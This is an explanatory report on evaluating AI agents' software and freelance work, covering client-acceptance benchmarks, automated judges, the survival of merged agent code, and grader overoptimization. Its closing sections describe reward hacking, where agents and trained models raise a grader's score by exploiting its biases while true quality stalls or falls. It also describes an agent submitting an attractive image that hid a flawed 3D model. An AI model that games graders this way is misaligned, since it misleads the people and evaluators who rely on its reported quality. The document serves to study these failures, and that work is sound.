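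The researchers read 92 of the AI reviewers' comments and judged 77 useful, so a low score doesn't mean that the comments were bad. The AI reviewers wrote more about edge cases and testing than people did, and less about design, documentation and maintainability. They passed only 7.9% to 27.0% of the tests derived from maintainability comments.

Many of those comments depended on a project's own conventions. In one, a reviewer at Lightning-AI wanted the code to read a setting the same way as the rest of the project, although the submitted version worked. Zhang and colleagues suggest writing such conventions down where agents can find them. A sentence in a style guide takes far less time to write than a 40-hour rubric, and it can improve the code before anyone grades it.

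## Would a paying client accept the work?

A client who never reads the code can't judge the work against a style guide. The wholesaler's office manager will judge the new orders page by using it, and won't notice whether the page size is set in one place or three. If it is set in three, the client will pay more for the next change.

Clients also discover some of their needs only when they see the result. The clerks might not say they need the newest orders first until they find those orders on the last page. FrontierCode tests whether agents can infer unstated requirements from the request and the code, but an agent couldn't infer this one from either. Clients also consider price and delivery time. A client might accept a plain but usable page tomorrow for $50 but reject the same page if it cost $500 and arrived next month.

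Several benchmarks try to get closer to this judgment by using work that clients paid for. SWE-Lancer (2025), an early one for software, is about whether language models could earn $1 million from freelance software engineering. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-Lancer as measuring how well models complete projects that had earlier led to real client payments. Those payments went to people, so they show what the job was worth, not what anyone would pay for a model's attempt.

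### The Remote Labor Index

The broadest test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It has 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The freelancers sold the researchers samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Every project includes a brief, any input files, and a professional's deliverable. The original work took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

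An evaluator reads the brief, studies the human deliverable and compares the agent's work with it. To pass, the agent's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the human deliverable does, and "a reasonable client" must be likely to accept it as the commissioned work. Minor flaws don't count against the agent if the human deliverable has similar ones. The majority verdict of three evaluators decides whether a project passes. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, partly because evaluators could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw.

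The software projects are mostly web development, game development, and web and mobile design. One brief is for a browser game in which falling objects merge, and another is for an interactive map of world happiness scores. Evaluators have to view the result in a web browser, so the researchers left out mobile apps, desktop programs and back-end development (server code that users never see). They also left out work on a client's live services, which would rule out the wholesaler's job. The remaining software is the kind whose quality is easiest to see from outside, and the published instructions don't include checking whether another programmer could maintain it.

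Mazeika and colleagues publish no separate score for software. In their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully completed a simple web visualization, but some agents' web games failed because the graphics were below a professional standard, even though the games worked. Automated tests of the games' rules would have missed this problem.

The index also leaves out most of the conversation between client and contractor. The researchers required every brief to be complete, and the agents' prompt includes "Do not ask any questions". Freelancers supplied the briefs after finishing the work, so a brief may include requirements that the client raised only halfway through. In the wholesaler's case, a brief written afterwards would probably mention the newest orders.

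### From 2.5% to 16%

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects, or 6 of the 240. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5 scores 15.8% on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, though some accounts, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the first result covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the rest could be evaluated. The two percentages imply that Fable 5 passed 35 of those 218 projects and 3 of the other 22. It still leads the RLI leaderboard, but the leaderboard has no entries for later models such as Claude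 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models might score well above 15.8%.

With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for Manus, so the increase isn't due to chance. It comes partly from better models and partly from a more generous setup. Agents in the first round had a budget of at most $30 per project, and some had only an hour. In mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticized each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. Brand and Burnham had already argued in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the original setup probably understated what the models could do.

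A score near 100% isn't a realistic target, because evaluators would sometimes prefer the original freelancer's work even to that of a second freelancer of equal skill. If evaluators never called a tie, the second freelancer would pass about half the time. The index has no human baseline like METR's golden patches. Its evaluators also know which deliverable is the human one, and their training covers common faults in AI work, which could make them stricter with the agents.

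### What the 94% agreement shows

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a deliverable passed. Because almost every deliverable failed, evaluators could agree this often by chance. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random, both would reject 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% and both would accept another 0.06%, so they would agree 95.1% of the time.

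This doesn't prove that the evaluators did no better than chance. Kappa depends heavily on the exact rate at which individual evaluators accepted work, and 2.5% was the best agent's final score, not that rate. Every disagreement requires one evaluator to accept, so two evaluators who disagree on 5.6% of deliverables must accept at least 2.8% on average, which is higher than 2.5%.

| Share that each evaluator accepts | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if they agree 94.4% of the time |
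|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | −0.03 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 |

Mazeika and colleagues don't report each evaluator's acceptance rate, agreement corrected for chance, or the formula for the 94.4%. The number could be the average agreement between pairs of evaluators or the share of projects on which all three agreed. If it is the share, three evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would score 92.7%, slightly below the reported figure. The researchers revised the instructions and audited the evaluators until agreement on a random subset reached at least 85%, a target that evaluators who rejected everything would also have met.

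Their audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, which guards against false positives. Two of them also re-evaluated one deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. That result is still consistent with up to 5.8% of rejections being wrong. At that rate, the best agent's true score would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%.

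Evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing one or calling them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% for random answers, a kappa of roughly 0.35. They made opposite choices in only 5.9% of cases. So they could tell, to some extent, which of two failed attempts was closer to acceptable.

The same percent agreement would be much stronger evidence of reliability today. If evaluators each accepted 15.8% of deliverables, chance agreement would be only 73%, and 94.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.79. But the mid-2026 update includes no new agreement figure, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

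### Why people still do the grading

Mazeika and colleagues used human graders because the grading is demanding. An evaluator may have to inspect a 3D model, play a game and watch a video. Detailed rubrics weren't enough in early trials, since a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its passing mark so that its acceptance rate on four earlier systems matched the human reviewers' rate of 3.3%, and then tried it on two newer models.

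| Work judged | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Unacceptable work that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% | At most about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | At least 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | At least 11% |

The last column follows from the formula for measured acceptance rates in the first section, treating people's verdicts as correct. Even if the judge accepted every acceptable GPT-5.5 deliverable, it must also have accepted at least 12% of the unacceptable ones to reach an overall rate of 17.9%. Its error rate on unacceptable work was about four times as high as on the earlier systems, so the passing mark no longer meant the same thing. Matching the overall rate on the earlier systems also doesn't show that the judge accepted the right projects.

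The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it is useful for a rough ranking. But it put Opus 4.8 only 0.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5, compared with 2.1 points in the human ranking. Even the human order of those two is uncertain, because people accepted only five more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5.

In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge that doesn't open the model can miss these flaws and overrate the work. The Center for AI Safety attributes judges' overestimates to agents' weak command of professional software.

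The critic agent may be another cause. The newer models had revised their work until an AI reviewer accepted it, so the remaining faults may have been the kind that AI reviewers tend to miss. The update doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't break down the judge's results by type of work, so the judge could be more reliable on a web page than on a building.

### Checklists and blind comparisons

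UpBench, from the company that runs Upwork, uses simpler jobs and a more explicit standard. Its 322 jobs were all fixed-price and completed in a single stage. Experienced freelancers, not the original clients, turn each job post into 5 to 20 criteria and mark an agent's work pass or fail on each. A job counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion labeled critical or important.

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs on its first attempt and GPT-5 completed 19.6%. Both did best in web, mobile and software development, where Claude completed 68% and GPT-5 completed 53%. The published percentages are consistent with a total of only 19 software jobs, so the 95% interval for Claude's 68% runs from about 46% to 85%.

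These scores are far above those on the RLI, but the jobs are easier and the standard is narrower. Under the instructions, rubric writers must avoid subjective words such as "professional", and graders must ignore quality beyond the stated criteria. Graders didn't see the original client's messages or the work the client received. In the published procedure, the agent gets the rubric along with the job, so it doesn't have to work out what the client would check. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't fully capture the taste, polish and communication that affect real acceptance. They haven't measured agreement between graders or reported a comparison with an automated grader.

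Unlike the RLI, UpBench lets agents revise their work. After a failed attempt, the agent receives the grader's comments and tries again. Between 18% and 23% of the failed jobs that got another attempt then passed, and Claude's total in software rose from 13 jobs to 16. Yi and colleagues didn't give agents a second attempt without comments, so part of the improvement may come from simply trying twice.

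*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, uses professional peers as graders. It has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, from 44 occupations, including software developer. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and supplied finished deliverables. Other experts in the same occupation then compared human and AI deliverables without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour. The blinding sometimes failed, for instance when Grok referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at first, matching or beating the human deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%.

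A client might still accept work that loses such a comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look again at a sample of GPT-5's losses. The experts' most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of the sample bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they thought GPT-5's version was better. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If the sampled losses were typical, no more than 18% of its deliverables (0.61 × 0.29) were unfit for use. The RLI's rating scale has no category for work that is worse than the professional's but still acceptable.

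GDPval also has an automated grader, based on GPT-5. Let H be an expert's verdict and A the grader's, where 1 means that the AI's deliverable is better, 0 that the human's is better, and 0.5 a tie. The agreement score is

agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|,

so a tie set against a clear preference earns half credit. The grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and experts' agreement with one another was 70.8%.

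The five-point gap understates how far the grader falls short of the experts, because some agreement would occur by chance. Two people who guessed evenly between the deliverables and never called a tie would score 50%. The grader scored 15.7 points above that level and the experts 20.8, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. If guesses were spread evenly over all three verdicts, the chance level would be 55.6% and the grader would achieve about two-thirds. Patwardhan and colleagues report no chance-corrected figure, arguing that the usual statistics are less well suited to this kind of scale, although they could have used weighted kappa.

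The grader agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which may reflect a bias toward output like its own. Its scores are also weak evidence about software. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, including 3 of the 5 software developer tasks, because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. The grader could run only Python, and the 3 software tasks needed other languages and downloaded components.

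| | Remote Labor Index | UpBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grades | Trained evaluators | Experienced freelancers | Experts in the same occupation |
| Against what | The human deliverable and a "reasonable client" | A list of criteria | The human deliverable, compared blind |
| Agreement between people | 94.4%, not corrected for chance | Not measured | 70.8%, with half credit for some ties |
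| Automated grader | Overstated two new models' scores by two to three times | None reported | 65.7% agreement with experts |

### The original client

None of these benchmarks showed the AI's work to the client who had commissioned the job, or measured whether that client was satisfied, would pay for it, or would hire the same contractor again. Where an RLI client paid, the payment is good evidence that the human's deliverable was acceptable, but not that the agent's was. The "reasonable client" is therefore another proxy, since it is an evaluator's idea of how somebody else would react. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how evaluators are helped to think like a paying customer instead of judging superficial features. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

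Evaluators could be stricter than real clients because they ignore price. An agent's attempt cost an average of $2.34 in the first round, compared with $633 for the professional's work. Many clients would accept a slightly worse result at that price. But evaluators could also be too lenient, since a client may have preferences that the brief left out, or find a fault after a week of use.

A client also has to find out whether cheap work is any good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 404 minutes to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. Suppose a client tries GPT-5 once and has the expert do the task whenever GPT-5's version fails to beat the human one, which happens 61% of the time. Including about 4 minutes for the model, the expected time is

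4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

That saves only 11%, even though the model works about 90 times as fast as the expert. The client would save more by accepting some of the subpar but usable work, but would save less if the reviewer missed a costly mistake.

Other evidence comes closer to the people who want the work done, but doesn't settle whether a paying client would accept AI-written software. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that the models couldn't yet automate that work. An organization knows its own needs better than a hired evaluator does, but the trial was small and mostly involved work other than software. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets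 for AI-related freelance projects. Clients set a budget before they see the result, so budgets reflect what clients want more than how satisfied they are.

Researchers could test the "reasonable client" standard directly by showing the original clients the human and AI deliverables without labels. Each client would say which they would accept, at what price, and what changes they wanted. Comparing those answers with the evaluators' verdicts would show whether evaluators are too strict or too lenient. For software, researchers would need to ask again after the clients had used it for a few weeks.

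## Does approved code hold up after it is merged?

A reviewer who approves a change is partly predicting that it will work in use and that other programmers will be able to build on it. Researchers can check this prediction by following the code after the merge. So far they have found little evidence that programmers replace agents' merged code sooner than people's, and the evidence that agents' code needs more bug fixes is disputed. But these studies mostly compare agents' code with people's. Nobody seems to have tested whether changes that reviewers or learned graders scored highly hold up better than changes they scored poorly.

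### What counts as holding up

A line's survival is how long it stays unchanged after the merge. A corrective change is a later change that repairs a fault, and a revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Defects are faults that users, developers or scanning tools find. Extension time is how long another developer takes to build on the code. It is the most direct test of maintainability, but measuring it usually requires an experiment.

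*SWE-chat* reports that 59.4% of agent-produced code survives into users' commits, but Tang and colleagues cite 44% from the same paper. *SWE-chat* also has a stricter measure that counts code the agent itself rewrote as lost, which may explain the difference. Neither figure covers what happens to the code after it is committed, including after a merge.

A deleted line isn't necessarily a bad one. Suppose the wholesaler's site uses version B of the pagination code, with six lines in `orders_on_page` and two in `page_count`. Three months later, the contractor adds pages for invoices and customers. A programmer deletes the six lines, writes a general function that all three pages can use, and describes the commit as "Fix duplicated paging code".

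| What counts as a failure | Failed lines |
|---|---|
| Any line that someone changes or deletes | 6 of 8 |
| Any line changed in a commit with "fix" in its message | 6 of 8 |
| Any line changed within 30 days of the merge | 0 of 8 |
| Any line changed to repair a fault | 0 of 8 |

This counts as healthy maintenance under the last rule. The stray 19 in `page_count` also counts as a success under all four rules, because nobody has changed it yet.

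*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes a commit in the lingo.dev project that restyled 128 lines written by Devin. In 111 of them, only names, values or formatting changed, so the commit counts as 128 modifications under one definition and 17 under another that excludes such changes. A keyword-based classifier labelled the commit a bug fix because its message began with "fix:", but two of three language models labelled it an improvement to working code.

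### How measurement decides the verdict

Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, and researchers have followed some for longer than others. Survival analysis allows for this. Each time lines change, it calculates what share of the lines still being followed stayed unchanged, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose researchers follow 100 lines, and 10 change on day 10 after merging. The project merged another 20 so late that the study ends before they reach day 60, with those lines still unchanged. On day 60, 7 of the other 70 change. Estimated survival past day 60 is (90 / 100) × (63 / 70) = 81%. Counting 83 of the original 100 lines as unchanged would give 83%, but that assumes the 20 late lines all lasted past day 60.

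Researchers compare two groups using a hazard ratio. If 10 of every 1,000 previously unchanged human lines change in a given week and 15 of every 1,000 previously unchanged agent lines do, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Within the same project, agents' lines were changed at an estimated 1.11 times the rate of people's lines (hazard ratio, 95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so they may last slightly longer than people's or somewhat less time. Across all projects, 75.8% of agents' lines were still unchanged at the end, compared with 65.6% of people's. But these raw figures don't account for agents' lines being newer on average, or for differences between projects in how much they use agents and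 how often they rewrite code.

Other studies have found different results. According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent they studied, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix within 30 days. Rahman and colleagues measured the same code in different ways to see how much such results depend on method.

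Rahman and colleagues used AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin. AIDev identifies an agent's work from traces such as branch names, bot accounts and co-author lines. The researchers selected 2,802 pull requests from 215 projects, 1,470 by agents and 1,332 by people, all merged before August 2025. They followed the 854,139 added lines until the end of that year.

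The results for Devin changed most. The table compares its code with human code across all the projects.

| How the researchers counted | Hazard ratio for Devin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive added lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Each line counts once, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
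| Each line counts once, with copied and generated files included | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.04 |

A single pull request to pdfme, a project for producing PDF files, supplied 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines. Only 4.8% of them changed. Devin's result therefore largely reflects this one contribution when every line counts equally. The last row includes third-party code copied into projects and tool-generated files. Most of these lines were in one bundled file in a human pull request. Including them raised the share of modified human lines from 25.0% to 46.5%, because every line in such a file can count as modified when a project regenerates it.

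One commit often changes many lines in a project at once, so those lines aren't independent evidence. If the researchers had treated them as independent, the interval in the first row would have been 0.88 to 0.91, and Devin's code would have seemed clearly longer-lived. They also compared Devin's code with human code across projects in 22 ways. Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 of these comparisons when the researchers assumed independence, but in only 3 when they allowed for lines from the same project changing together. Randomly shuffling the agent and human labels produced about as many significant results.

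Comparing code within the same project is fairer, but only 31 projects had both Devin and human code. That comparison could reliably detect only a difference of threefold or more, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the two are equal.

The results for the other four agents were more consistent. Their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and for a significantly shorter time in only one, which tracked code by line number. In a manual check, 36% of the modifications recorded by that method were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows a line when it moves. Taken individually, only Copilot had a clear advantage, with a hazard ratio of 0.65 within projects. These results give little support to the idea that agents write disposable code, at least for those of early and mid-2025.

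Individual projects can differ sharply from the average. In wandb/weave, 17% of the 332 lines written by these four agents changed, compared with 93% of the 296 lines written by humans. In lyqht/mini-qr, 73% of the 30 agent-written lines changed, compared with 1% of the 1,068 human-written lines.

### Does agents' code need more bug fixes?

Lines written by agents and by people can last equally long but change for different reasons. Xia and Miller found that bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of people's. Within projects, the hazard ratio for all corrective changes was 1.49, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.12. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code.

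This result depends on which commits are counted as fixes. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the ratio was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither was statistically significant. The second ratio deserves more weight because the language models agreed with human labels at a kappa of about 0.7, compared with 0.38 for the keyword rules. Two people labelling the same commits agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.68.

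Xia and Miller labelled commits with rules, and used a language model for unclear cases. Their labels matched one author's at a kappa of 0.94 on 100 commits, so poor labelling is not an obvious explanation for their result. They also ran security scanners on the code as it was added, which doesn't require interpreting later commits. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many warnings per line as people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Such warnings can be false alarms, but together with the estimate of 1.37, they make it somewhat more likely than not that agents' code needs more fixes than people's.

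### Five agents and a human baseline

Agents may differ more from one another than they do from people. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev with 4,027 human ones. The human sample came from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests, and covered the same period, December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan limited the number from each project so that none would dominate, then looked at what happened in the 90 days after each merge.

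| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed significantly from people's. However, the agent and human pull requests were only loosely matched by project. Only 9,750 agent pull requests came from the 810 shared projects, while the revert comparison used 23,248, so at least 58% of those compared came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. Codex's low revert rate could partly reflect projects where reverts are rare.

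The revert measure is also rough. Kraishan searched for commits that touched the pull request's most-changed file and whose messages looked like reverts. The published method doesn't include a check that the commit undid that particular pull request. A frequently edited file could therefore produce false matches, which may be why even the human rate is above 11%.

Kraishan also measured churn, defined as the number of follow-up commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines in the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest median, at 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. At those sizes, the rates equal about 2.5 follow-up commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people, so most of its apparent advantage comes from having larger pull requests. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar measure to their data and found no significant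 difference between any agent and people after accounting for differences between projects.

### What repository histories leave out

Developers don't assign tasks to agents at random. They may give an agent a well-specified addition and keep a risky redesign for themselves, in which case the agent's code would last longer even if the agent and developer were equally skilled. The four supervised agents also wrote more lines in new files and test files, where lines change later than elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues adjusted for file type, age and recent activity, and the agents' advantage remained when they counted only structural changes, but they couldn't adjust for the type of task.

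Authorship labels are incomplete too. In an audit of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributed to agents, an agent had made substantive code changes in 89%, and 6% were human work. In a sample of 200 supposedly human pull requests, an estimated 5.5% showed signs of AI authorship and 21% came from automation bots, such as programs that update dependencies. The bots contributed few lines, and Rahman and colleagues found that plausible amounts of hidden AI code didn't reverse the results. But a developer who pastes in code from a chatbot may leave no trace, so nobody knows how much AI code goes undetected.

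These studies include only merged code. If reviewers are stricter with agents, the agents' merged code will be better than their typical output. A proper test of reviewers' judgement would compare approved changes with rejected ones, but researchers can't see how the rejected changes would have fared.

Finally, code can survive because nobody uses it. If the contractor's agent added an order-export button that no clerk ever clicked, the button's code could stay unchanged for years while the code for the busy orders page changed every month. A programmer may also leave a confusing function alone for fear of breaking it. Data on how often people use a feature would help distinguish these cases from code that lasts because it is good.

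### When another developer takes over

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured how hard code is to change after it is written. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, developers added the same feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

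AI saved the first group a median of 30.7% of their time. Borg and colleagues then compared developers in the second group who took over code written with AI and those who took over code written without it. They found no significant difference in how long the two sets of developers took or in the quality of the code they produced.

The study could have missed a moderate negative effect, however. The researchers wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Nearly half of all participants worked with interruptions, so many completion times are their own estimates. The first phase wasn't randomized, because the researchers let people work in the way they preferred. Fewer of the AI users were advanced Java developers, though the analysis adjusted for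 Java skill.

The experiment's larger limitation is its age, because it ran from October 2024 to January 2025, when developers mostly used AI for code completion and chat. A developer who accepts suggestions a few lines at a time may shape the result far more than one who delegates a whole feature. A more recent experiment by Patel and colleagues found that agents often did worse when building on agents' code, but it used agents rather than people to continue the work.

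In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with human programmers, but had them extend their own code. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either an agent that edited files directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students built a variant of tic-tac-toe, answered 12 questions about their code, and then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot.

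Agent users did better on the first task but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on understanding their code. They did only slightly better on the extension, and did worse on it after the researchers adjusted for performance on the first task. The adjusted result is hard to interpret because a student who matched the agent users' first results with only a chatbot was probably unusually capable. The analysis included a background quiz, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't fully measure programming skill.

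How students reviewed the agent's edits also seemed to matter. Those who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. However, the groups had only seven and six students, and the file-by-file group had also scored higher on the background quiz.

### From review scores to later outcomes

No published study seems to link scores from individual reviewers or learned graders to what happened to the code after it was merged. OpenHands trained its critic on code survival, but only up to the merge. Borg and colleagues cite earlier research connecting CodeScene's Code Health score with maintenance costs and defects, but Code Health is a static measure that CodeScene sells, and two of its researchers wrote one of the main studies.

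The closest evidence on human review comes from Xia and Miller, who compared 177 projects. The hazard ratio of a project's agent-written lines to its human-written lines was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. This is consistent with review catching code that would otherwise need changing soon.

This is weak support, though. The study counted any change to a line, not just bug fixes. The researchers chose the model's six project characteristics after exploring the same data, and these explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The interval for the review effect barely excluded zero. Xia and Miller also associate weak testing with a higher hazard ratio for agents' code, but their published estimate has the opposite sign: the ratio was higher in projects that changed more test files, though not significantly. Projects that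 skip review may also differ in many other ways, such as having a single developer who merges quickly and rewrites often.

Pull requests that get more review aren't reliably reverted less often either. In Kraishan's data, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews, the most of any agent, and projects reverted them about as often as pull requests written by people. Codex's pull requests typically received one or two quick reviews and had the lowest revert rate. Those review records cover only about 5% of Codex's pull requests and half of Copilot's. Reviewers may also spend more time on changes that look risky, which would make careful review seem ineffective even if it prevented many reverts.

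## What happens when code is selected or trained to please the grader?

Studies of how well learned graders agree with people mostly use code that nobody chose for its score. Developers also use graders to pick the best of several attempts and to train models, and a grader that is accurate enough for measurement can fail at both. Its unrelated errors mostly cancel out when an evaluator compares two agents' average scores over 500 tasks, but not when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 attempts at one task, because an attempt can win by being overrated as well as by being good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

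### Choosing the best of 16

Suppose that score and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4. Each then follows a bell curve, and code that scores s standard deviations above average is, on average, 0.4s standard deviations above average in quality. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. For the chosen attempt,

expected score = 1.77 and expected true quality = 0.4 × 1.77 ≈ 0.71.

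Selection has improved the code, since a random attempt would average 0 on both score and quality. But a perfect grader would have raised quality by 1.77, and anyone who equates the score with quality overestimates the improvement by a factor of 2.5.

Selecting attempts by grader score can make the agent with worse code score higher. Suppose a rival agent submits its first attempt, and its code is typically one standard deviation better than the first agent's unselected attempts. If the grader's errors are unrelated to quality, that advantage adds only 0.4 to the rival's expected score. The rival's expected quality is higher than that of the first agent's selected attempt (1 versus 0.71), but its expected score is lower (0.4 versus 1.77).

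### When more attempts make the code worse

With normal errors, extra attempts always raise the expected quality, though by less each time. Rare, very large errors change this. Suppose one attempt in 50 contains something that the grader greatly overrates, such as a comment asserting that the code is correct. Suppose also that these attempts are of average quality, and that the overrating varies so much that the most overrated attempt always scores highest.

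| Attempts | Chance that at least one is wildly overrated | Winner's quality, normal errors only | Winner's quality, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| 256 | 99% | 1.13 | 0.01 |

The developer would see the winning score rise all the way down the table.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this problem for heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values much more often than a bell curve does. They proved that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of everything above a score cut-off returns to the overall average as the cut-off rises. If the independent error is sufficiently light-tailed, average quality can keep rising with the cut-off. The scores from the two open reward models they tested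 looked mostly light-tailed. This is only mildly reassuring, because they also think real errors are probably not independent of quality.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts may be safer than training a model on the scores. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for one class of heavy-tailed scores, the highest score can grow only slowly with the number of attempts. That limits how much the score can rise without a matching gain in quality, but it doesn't guarantee that quality improves.

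### Measuring the rise and fall

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's score as true quality and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then used the smaller models to select responses or train a language model. The large model's score first rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. For best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n attempts, they found that

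R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

R is the gain in the large model's score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the outputs from the model's usual ones. The values of α and β depend on the smaller reward model. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.90 for 16 attempts, peaks at 1.00 for about 147, and falls to 0.66 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

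Larger reward models and more training comparisons generally gave better results. Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed, independent errors can't explain the fall in quality, because with such errors quality always rises with the score. Their experiments used GPT-3 models and general instructions, not software projects, and "true quality" was also a model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

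In *SpecBench* (2026), a later study of code, agents repeatedly revised code to improve a public score, while a private score measured real performance. The public score pulled further ahead of the private one as the agents took more steps. Having agents critically review their work helped under narrow conditions on one set of tasks, but not consistently on the other.

### Errors that a model can learn

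Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high scores become more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an LLM judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Best-of-n selection can pick attempts that benefit from a grader's random errors or its consistent biases. Training mainly exploits the biases, because a model can learn that long explanations raise a grader's scores, but random errors have no pattern to learn.

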